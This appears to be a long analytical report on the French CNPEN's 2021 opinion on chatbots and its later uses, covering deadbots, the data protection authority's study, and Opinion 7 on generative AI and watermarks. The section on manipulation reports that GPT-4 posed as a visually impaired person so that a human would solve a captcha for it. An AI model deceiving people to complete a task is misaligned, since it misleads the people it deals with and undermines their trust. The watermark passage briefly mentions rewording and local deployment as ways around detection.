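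The objection from dignity goes further than the one from consent. Some of those who answered the committee's questionnaire wanted to forbid any new speech in a dead person's name. The committee considered dignity a major moral concept but admitted that it is hard to define in both law and philosophy. A footnote cites a 1995 case in which the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, held that a town could ban "dwarf-tossing", a show in which spectators threw a man of small stature, even though the man had consented and was paid. If dignity can override a living man's consent, it might also override a person's consent to a future deadbot, though the committee did not draw this conclusion.

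It is also unclear what dignity would require in practice. CNIL cites a 2018 proposal by Carl Öhman and Luciano Floridi to treat the data of the dead as an "informational human body" and protect it from commercial use, much as museums follow ethical rules for human remains. This would seriously hinder companies that sell deadbots by subscription, but would have less effect on a relative who builds one at home. Others argue that deadbots can harm the living, who may censor themselves for fear that a chatbot will reveal their secrets after they die. This argument doesn't depend on whether the dead can be harmed.

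### Comfort and grief

After several familiar phrases, a deadbot may produce something offensive or entirely out of character, and the mourner will wonder whether it was a mistake, a misunderstanding or a message. CNPEN expected such moments to be brief but painful. It also thought that users who know they are talking to a machine may ignore this for the sake of the illusion, rather like people at a séance. The opinion cites individual stories but no study of mourners.

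There is a serious case that deadbots can console the bereaved. The sociologist Fiorenza Gamba, whom CNIL cites at length, argues that they let survivors decide how long to mourn and how to say goodbye, and that people have always tried to keep a connection with the dead. In a South Korean documentary broadcast in February 2020, a mother wearing a virtual reality headset met an avatar of her daughter, who had died of cancer at seven. Critics feared this would encourage denial. The mother wrote that the meeting was part of her mourning and that she did not imagine the relationship continuing afterwards.

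Researchers also disagree about what mourning should achieve. In older studies, they treat grief as a process that people must complete before they can return to normal life, while in more recent ones they accept that a lasting bond with the dead can be healthy. A time limit on deadbots makes sense if people must complete their grief, but it could deprive mourners of something harmless if a lasting bond can be healthy.

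Newer reports do not establish whether chatbots that imitate the dead help or harm mourners. Linternaute's *C'était tellement intense* (2026) describes an experiment in which volunteers talked with "generative ghosts", AI imitations of their dead relatives. The volunteers had the impression of really talking with the person, which supports the committee's view that people can feel the presence of the dead while knowing that they are talking to a machine. Researchers would have to follow mourners for months to find out whether such intense conversations help or hurt them. QOSHE's *AI ‘deadbots’ can fuel pathological grief* (2026), an opinion piece by a public health academic, warns of the harm but does not measure it.

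### Recommendations 11 and 12

In Recommendation 11, the committee asks the legislator to adopt specific regulation on chatbots that imitate the speech of the dead ("deadbots"), after "an extensive ethical reflection at the societal level". Just before this recommendation, the committee wrote that society could either forbid deadbots or regulate them. It left the content of the law to that debate.

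Recommendation 12 says that developers must respect human dignity, "which does not end with death", while seeking to protect the mental health of users. It then calls for rules on six matters:

- the consent of the dead person
- the collection and reuse of their data
- the deadbot's operating time
- the vocabulary it uses
- the name given to it
- the specific conditions of its use

The committee did not propose a limit for any of them. The Japanese robot was limited to 49 days of operation and to recorded words, which suggests how strict such limits could be. Restricting other deadbots to recorded words would amount to a ban, since they could no longer say anything new. A list of forbidden words would be milder, but it would work badly with a large language model, which can write a hurtful sentence using only ordinary words. A rule on names seems more practical. It could, for instance, prevent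 a deadbot from introducing itself simply as the dead person.

Operating time is more complicated than the recommendation suggests, because deadbots can also end too soon. According to CNIL, half of the 658 digital death services that researchers and a specialist website had listed by 2017 no longer existed in 2024. When a service closes, its customers may suffer what the philosopher Debra Bassett calls a "second loss". A good rule would therefore limit how long a deadbot may run and require companies to warn users before it stops.

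### What the data protection authority found

CNIL's study came from its innovation laboratory and does not necessarily reflect the authority's own views. It cites the opinion several times. One passage wrongly dates the opinion to 2019, but a later one gives the right year and repeats the list in recommendation 12. The study also discusses the committee's warning about offensive or uncharacteristic remarks. Claude Kirchner, who directed the committee, is also a member of the council of experts that advises CNIL on future issues.

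The study sets out the gaps in the law more fully than the opinion. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to the dead, but it allows member states to make their own rules. Denmark extends the regulation's protection for ten years after death. In France, Article 85 of the Data Protection Act (the opinion numbers it 86), in force since 2016, lets people leave instructions for storing, deleting or passing on their data. The government never issued the decrees needed for a central register of general instructions, so people have to leave these instructions with someone such as a notary.

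If the dead person left no instructions, French heirs can close that person's accounts and object to further processing of the data. An heir could therefore object to a deadbot that someone else had made, which qualifies the committee's claim that the decision lies entirely with the user. The right to object is little help if the heir made the deadbot. None of these provisions was written for chatbots that produce new speech.

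A polling firm surveyed 2,112 adults online for CNIL in November 2024. Only 8% were certain that they would let their relatives use their data to train an AI after their death, and another 20% thought it likely. Even fewer than this combined 28%, about 23%, would talk with an AI version of a dead relative. People were about as reluctant when they could choose the material for the AI while alive, so the authors concluded that people reject the practice itself and don't just fear losing control of their data. Half would also prefer their social media content to be deleted after their death, according to CNIL's *10th IP Report* (2025), which summarizes the study.

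These answers might change. Men, young people, graduates, heavy users of social media and people who had already dealt with a dead person's online account were more open to deadbots. The researchers suggested that familiarity could make deadbots more acceptable, though a survey taken at one moment cannot show this. The respondents were also members of the general public considering an imagined situation, and people may answer differently once they are in mourning.

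The study's advice is milder than the opinion's. It accepts that deadbots may have no effect on users, or may even help them grieve and preserve memories, but recommends that companies systematically inform users of the risks. Platforms that hold many personal conversations could let users refuse in advance to have their data turned into a chatbot. The lawyer Edina Harbinja calls this right "do not bot me", although she concedes that it would be hard to apply internationally. The study also suggests testing deadbots for harm to mental health and correcting them, modelled on the impact assessments that the Council of Europe proposed for brain data in March 2025. This would give developers a more definite task than recommendation 12, which calls for them to protect users' mental health but doesn't specify how.

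### Has France held the debate or passed the law?

France has held at least part of the debate. On 15 October 2025, CNIL devoted its annual ethics event to the privacy of the dead and the memory of the living, and presented the study as a way to open a public discussion. One event and one report are much less than the "extensive" reflection the committee wanted before any law.

France does not appear to have a law specific to deadbots. CNIL's 2025 survey of French legislation found only general rules about data, privacy, inheritance and copyright. In November 2026, *Après notre mort, nos données reposent‑elles en paix ?* (Bony and Veremme, 2026) still described the legal position of data after death as unclear. For now, a French company that wants to sell a deadbot has to work out its obligations from laws written for other purposes.

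## How was the opinion used once large language models spread?

The committee used the chatbot opinion most clearly in its Opinion No. 7, on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code on request). Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister delegate for digital affairs, asked for the committee's advice on 20 February 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The committee adopted Opinion No. 7 on 30 June, just over four months after the request, while the chatbot opinion had taken more than two years.

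CNPEN's *Ethical issues of generative artificial intelligence systems* (2023), the English version of Opinion 7, has ten recommendations on design and twelve on governance. Laurence Devillers and Alexei Grinbaum led the work again, this time with Raja Chatila, a professor of AI and robotics. The committee heard two people from Google, one from the AI company Hugging Face, and four from the French government and public bodies. The list includes no doctor or sociologist, although the committee had heard both for the chatbot opinion. This may be one reason Opinion 7 focuses more on how companies build models and less on the people who talk to them.

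### What the committee kept and what it dropped

Recommendation C1 repeats design principle 1 from the 2021 opinion almost word for word. The committee added only that the search for a technical solution should be methodical and based on research. It still gave no guidance on whether to release a model when the search fails.

Other requests changed more as the committee turned from chatbots to the models behind them:

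| Subject | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human traits | Manufacturers limit personification and explain the biases it causes | Model suppliers apply controls and filters, and explain the biases |
| Bias | Developers seek technical solutions in the algorithm, parameters and data | Designers measure bias with standard tests and publish the results on release |
| Conversation data | New rules follow the example of health data | New rules follow the existing framework for personal data |
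| Human or machine? | People learn that they are talking to a machine | Designers put a hidden mark in the text |
| Education | Public authorities evaluate the effects on pupils | Schools consider generative AI only after studies of its effects |
| Environment | Authorities and companies study energy use | Designers disclose more, using a common measure |

The request on bias improved most, because outsiders can check whether a company has published its test results. The change on human traits is more doubtful, because the 2023 wording covers only the model's supplier. The supplier can train the model not to claim feelings, but another company, which the 2021 wording covered, may build a product on that model and give it a name, a face and a warm voice.

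The later text's 22 recommendations omit several requests from the 2021 opinion. None mentions deadbots, toys or vulnerable people, and none requires a user's consent to being influenced, as recommendation 5 of the 2021 opinion did. The committee did not withdraw these requests. It wrote that it wished to extend "some arguments" from the chatbot opinion to large language models, so the two texts are best read together.

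Opinion 7 cites the chatbot opinion in three footnotes. The first supports a remark about how machines interpret words in context. The second supports the claim that confident answers in the first person can lead to manipulation. This is a loose use of the source, because the committee found "I" troubling for other reasons in 2021. The third gives the source of a long quotation on responsibility.

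That quotation is not exact. In the French version, CNPEN joined sentences from two pages and added a reference to responsibility under regulation. The English version of the quotation ends with a different sentence. The meaning hardly changes, but anyone quoting the 2021 text should take it from the original. The committee also repeated a technical mistake in both languages, writing that transformers learn without being influenced by the order of the tokens (the words or pieces of words a model processes).

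### Manipulation that nobody planned

The 2021 recommendations covered malicious manipulation and manipulation intended by the manufacturer. In 2023 CNPEN added the case of designers who mean no harm but cannot predict what their model will write. A user may feel incompetent beside a machine that writes well, or reveal a company's secrets to it because it seems to care. What looks like advice from the model may also worsen an existing psychological condition.

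Recommendation G8 makes the providers of models and those who deploy applications based on them legally accountable, so the committee's heading for this section, "User manipulation without responsibility", does not mean that companies escape responsibility. G8 is more useful to someone who has suffered harm than the 2021 formula, which divided responsibility among four parties case by case.

The committee's recommendations on manipulation are weaker than its analysis of the problem. It followed that analysis with two recommendations, one for designers to test for bias and one for a platform to share good and bad practices. A model could pass every test for bias and still encourage a user's delusion. As in 2021, the committee made no recommendation about what developers should reward during training.

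One of its examples was also hard to reconcile with its view of lying. GPT-4 had pretended to be a visually impaired person to get an internet user to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep machines out. The committee wrote that this created "the illusion" of lying, though the user was in fact deceived. In 2021 it had explained a chatbot's false statements mainly by false sentences in its data. That explanation does not fit the captcha case, where the false statement helped the model complete its task.

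### Watermarks

A large language model writes one token at a time, choosing from a list of likely candidates. A watermark shifts these choices into a pattern that readers do not notice but software can detect.

Suppose that a secret rule marks half of all tokens as favoured at each step, and that the model chooses those tokens more often. In a text of 200 tokens, a person who doesn't know the rule would use about 100 favoured tokens, while the model might use 130. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7, so 130 is more than four standard deviations above the average. Chance would produce such a result in fewer than one text in 10,000. A 20-token reply with 13 favoured tokens has the same proportion, but it is weak evidence because chance produces at least that many about 13% of the time.

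CNPEN therefore wanted watermarks in texts that are "sufficiently long and elaborate". It asked designers to introduce them (recommendation C6) and regulators to make them compulsory (G4). It argued that if a text defrauds or manipulates its readers, it must be possible to find out whether the author is a person who can be held responsible.

The committee admitted that no watermark is certain to work. A good one has to survive attempts to erase it, such as rewording the text. It should also be interoperable, so that one detector works on the output of every company's model. These aims conflict, since a method that every company shares is probably easier for an attacker to learn. The committee also favoured publishing models openly, under conditions, but it did not discuss the fact that people who run a model on their own computers can leave the watermark out.

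The disclosure called for in recommendation 2 of the 2021 opinion helps the person in the conversation, while a watermark mostly helps someone who receives the text later, such as a teacher marking an essay.

The 2021 opinion makes no recommendation on watermarks, but it shares the concern behind them, that people should be able to tell whether a speaker is human. Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis argued for watermarks in a 2022 paper, *The Ethical Need for Watermarks in Machine-Generated Language*, which Opinion 7 cites alongside technical work by others.

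The AI Act now requires providers to mark generated content in a machine-readable form. This matches the committee's request but does not show that the committee influenced the law. The committee also wanted the Act to treat generative systems and the models behind them as high-risk once they were on the market, but legislators instead set separate duties for general-purpose models.

### The warning against over-policing

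Recommendation C2 has no counterpart in the 2021 opinion. In it, the committee told designers to keep restrictions on their models reasonable and proportionate to "proven risks", and not to alter the generated language more than necessary, particularly for regulatory or ideological reasons.

CNPEN was partly worried about who sets the restrictions. Developers commonly ask human annotators to compare a model's answers, then train the model towards the preferred ones. CNPEN pointed out that annotators follow the company's instructions, often for low pay, and may not share the users' culture. Nobody outside the company verifies the process, and the resulting filters can look like censorship. The committee had not raised this concern in 2021, when it asked manufacturers to remove insults from training data.

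C2 is difficult to combine with the rest of Opinion 7, because designers who may restrict a model only against proven risks cannot act on suspected ones. Recommendation C7 calls for filters to keep users from attributing an inner life to the model, and C8 calls for designers to look for unknown effects before release. The committee also drew on the philosopher Hans Jonas, whose work inspired the European debate on the precautionary principle, which is meant for cases in which proof would come too late.

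### Who else cited the opinion?

The most extensive documented use of the opinion outside the committee is by COMETS, the ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research organisation. COMETS's *Le phénomène d'attachement aux robots dits « sociaux »* (2024) deals with people's attachment to "social robots", a term that includes chatbots. COMETS endorsed the recommendations of CNPEN and other bodies and summarised them in a long footnote. The summary covers nine of the 2021 opinion's thirteen recommendations, omitting those on default names and voices, insults, physiological data and work. Other footnotes cite the 2021 opinion on responsibility, the projection of human traits, and manipulation.

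COMETS built on the opinion but addressed public researchers rather than companies. It argued that public laboratories also encourage attachment when they study how to make machines more engaging, often without thinking enough about the purpose. It asked researchers to question whether a robot needs a human form or simulated emotions. It also called for long-term studies of users in realistic conditions and for an observatory to collect the data. In 2021, CNPEN had asked for research on long-term effects, but three years later COMETS still found it hard to draw scientifically validated lessons.

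COMETS cited more serious cases than most of CNPEN's. One was Jaswant Singh Chail, who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II in December 2021, reportedly with encouragement from a virtual girlfriend on the app Replika. COMETS also mentioned soldiers who risked their lives to save bomb-disposal robots. It suggested in a footnote that researchers who design such machines are in principle protected from attachment because they know how the machines work. That looks doubtful, since the next footnote describes Blake Lemoine, who worked on LaMDA at Google and declared it sentient. His case fits CNPEN's view that knowing about the machine does not remove the illusion.

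COMETS was not wholly independent of CNPEN, since its working group included two CNPEN members, Chatila and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia. The data protection authority's study of deadbots, which also cites the opinion, has a similar link through Claude Kirchner. A 2026 lecture handout by Parlier and Lafont recommends Opinions 3 and 7 together as further reading. All these citations are French, and none comes from a law or a parliamentary report. They show that French ethics bodies continued to refer to the opinion, but they give little evidence of its readership elsewhere.

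Similar subject matter is much weaker evidence that a text used the opinion. France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council also covers work, education, health and disability in its opinion on AI (CESE, 2025), but almost any general report on AI would. Tassinari, De Martino and Ferguson (2024) compare major texts on AI ethics with three cases of chatbots and other talking machines at work, using interviews with users and designers. They argue that ethical practice depends on the workplace in ways that universal principles miss. Similar interviews would be a good way to test CNPEN's worries about isolation and loss of autonomy at work.

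In May 2024, the government created a permanent successor to the pilot committee by decree, the National Consultative Committee for Digital Ethics (CCNEN). In a press release on its appointments, CCNEN (2025) presented its work as a continuation of CNPEN's. Its president is Kirchner, one of the people behind the opinion. The programme for a conference on AI companions also lists him as a session chair (Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne, 2026).

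In April 2026 the new committee and the CCNE published a joint opinion on devices that use neural data, announced in CCNE and CCNEN's *Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques* (2026). Its subject is close to that of recommendation 9, on chatbots that read body data, but the opinion does not cite it.

### Which premises have aged?

In 2021 CNPEN wrote that a chatbot "has no common sense" and may produce phrases such as "lyrical milk" that correspond to nothing in human life. It added that chatbots could rarely check whether their statements were true, and then only formally. By 2023 the mistakes had become less obvious. In Opinion 7, CNPEN reproduced a conversation in which LaMDA correctly answered that Yuri Gagarin never landed on the Moon, but then said he had brought back Moon rocks.

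These descriptions no longer fit the best models. In late 2026 these models can follow long conversations, look up sources, run code to test an answer, and write mathematical proofs that another program can check. They still make mistakes, but few users will come across anything like "lyrical milk".

The committee believed that chatbots understand nothing, and concluded that they would talk nonsense and could not be responsible for what they said. The first conclusion has held up poorly. The second has other support, because a chatbot is not a legal person and cannot pay compensation to someone it has harmed. The victim needs a person or a company to answer for the damage, whether or not models understand language. The recommendations on disclosure, consent to influence and responsibility at work therefore remain mostly valid as models improve.

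Other requests depended more on the limits of chatbots at the time. Design principle 7 was meant to help users make sense of strange replies. Users now need more help doubting answers that seem coherent, because a fluent mistake, unlike a strange reply, gives no sign that anything is wrong. Recommendation 4's rule that a chatbot should not return insults is still sensible. But removing insults from the training data is no longer the obvious method, since developers can train a model on huge amounts of text and correct its behaviour afterwards.

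Recommendation 8 is only partly out of date. Patients should still know that a medical chatbot is not a doctor, however good it becomes. But how much trust is "excessive" depends on how often the chatbot is right, so a standard that suited a 2021 chatbot may be wrong for a current one.

Manufacturers also have fewer excuses as models improve. In 2021 a company could plausibly argue that its chatbot had no way to check a claim, but that argument is harder to make about a model that can look up sources.

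A deadbot that imitates the dead person better will make fewer of the offensive or uncharacteristic remarks that worried the committee, but it may also make the illusion harder to resist. The objections based on consent and dignity apply however good the imitation is.

The committee also assumed that a chatbot mainly talks. It knew that chatbots could perform simple actions, such as switching on lights or assigning tasks, but most of its recommendations concern conversation. Under design principle 4, chatbots should be able to save parts of their conversations as evidence. Current models can also carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A record of the conversation is not enough for them, since it may not show which files a model changed or which messages it sent.
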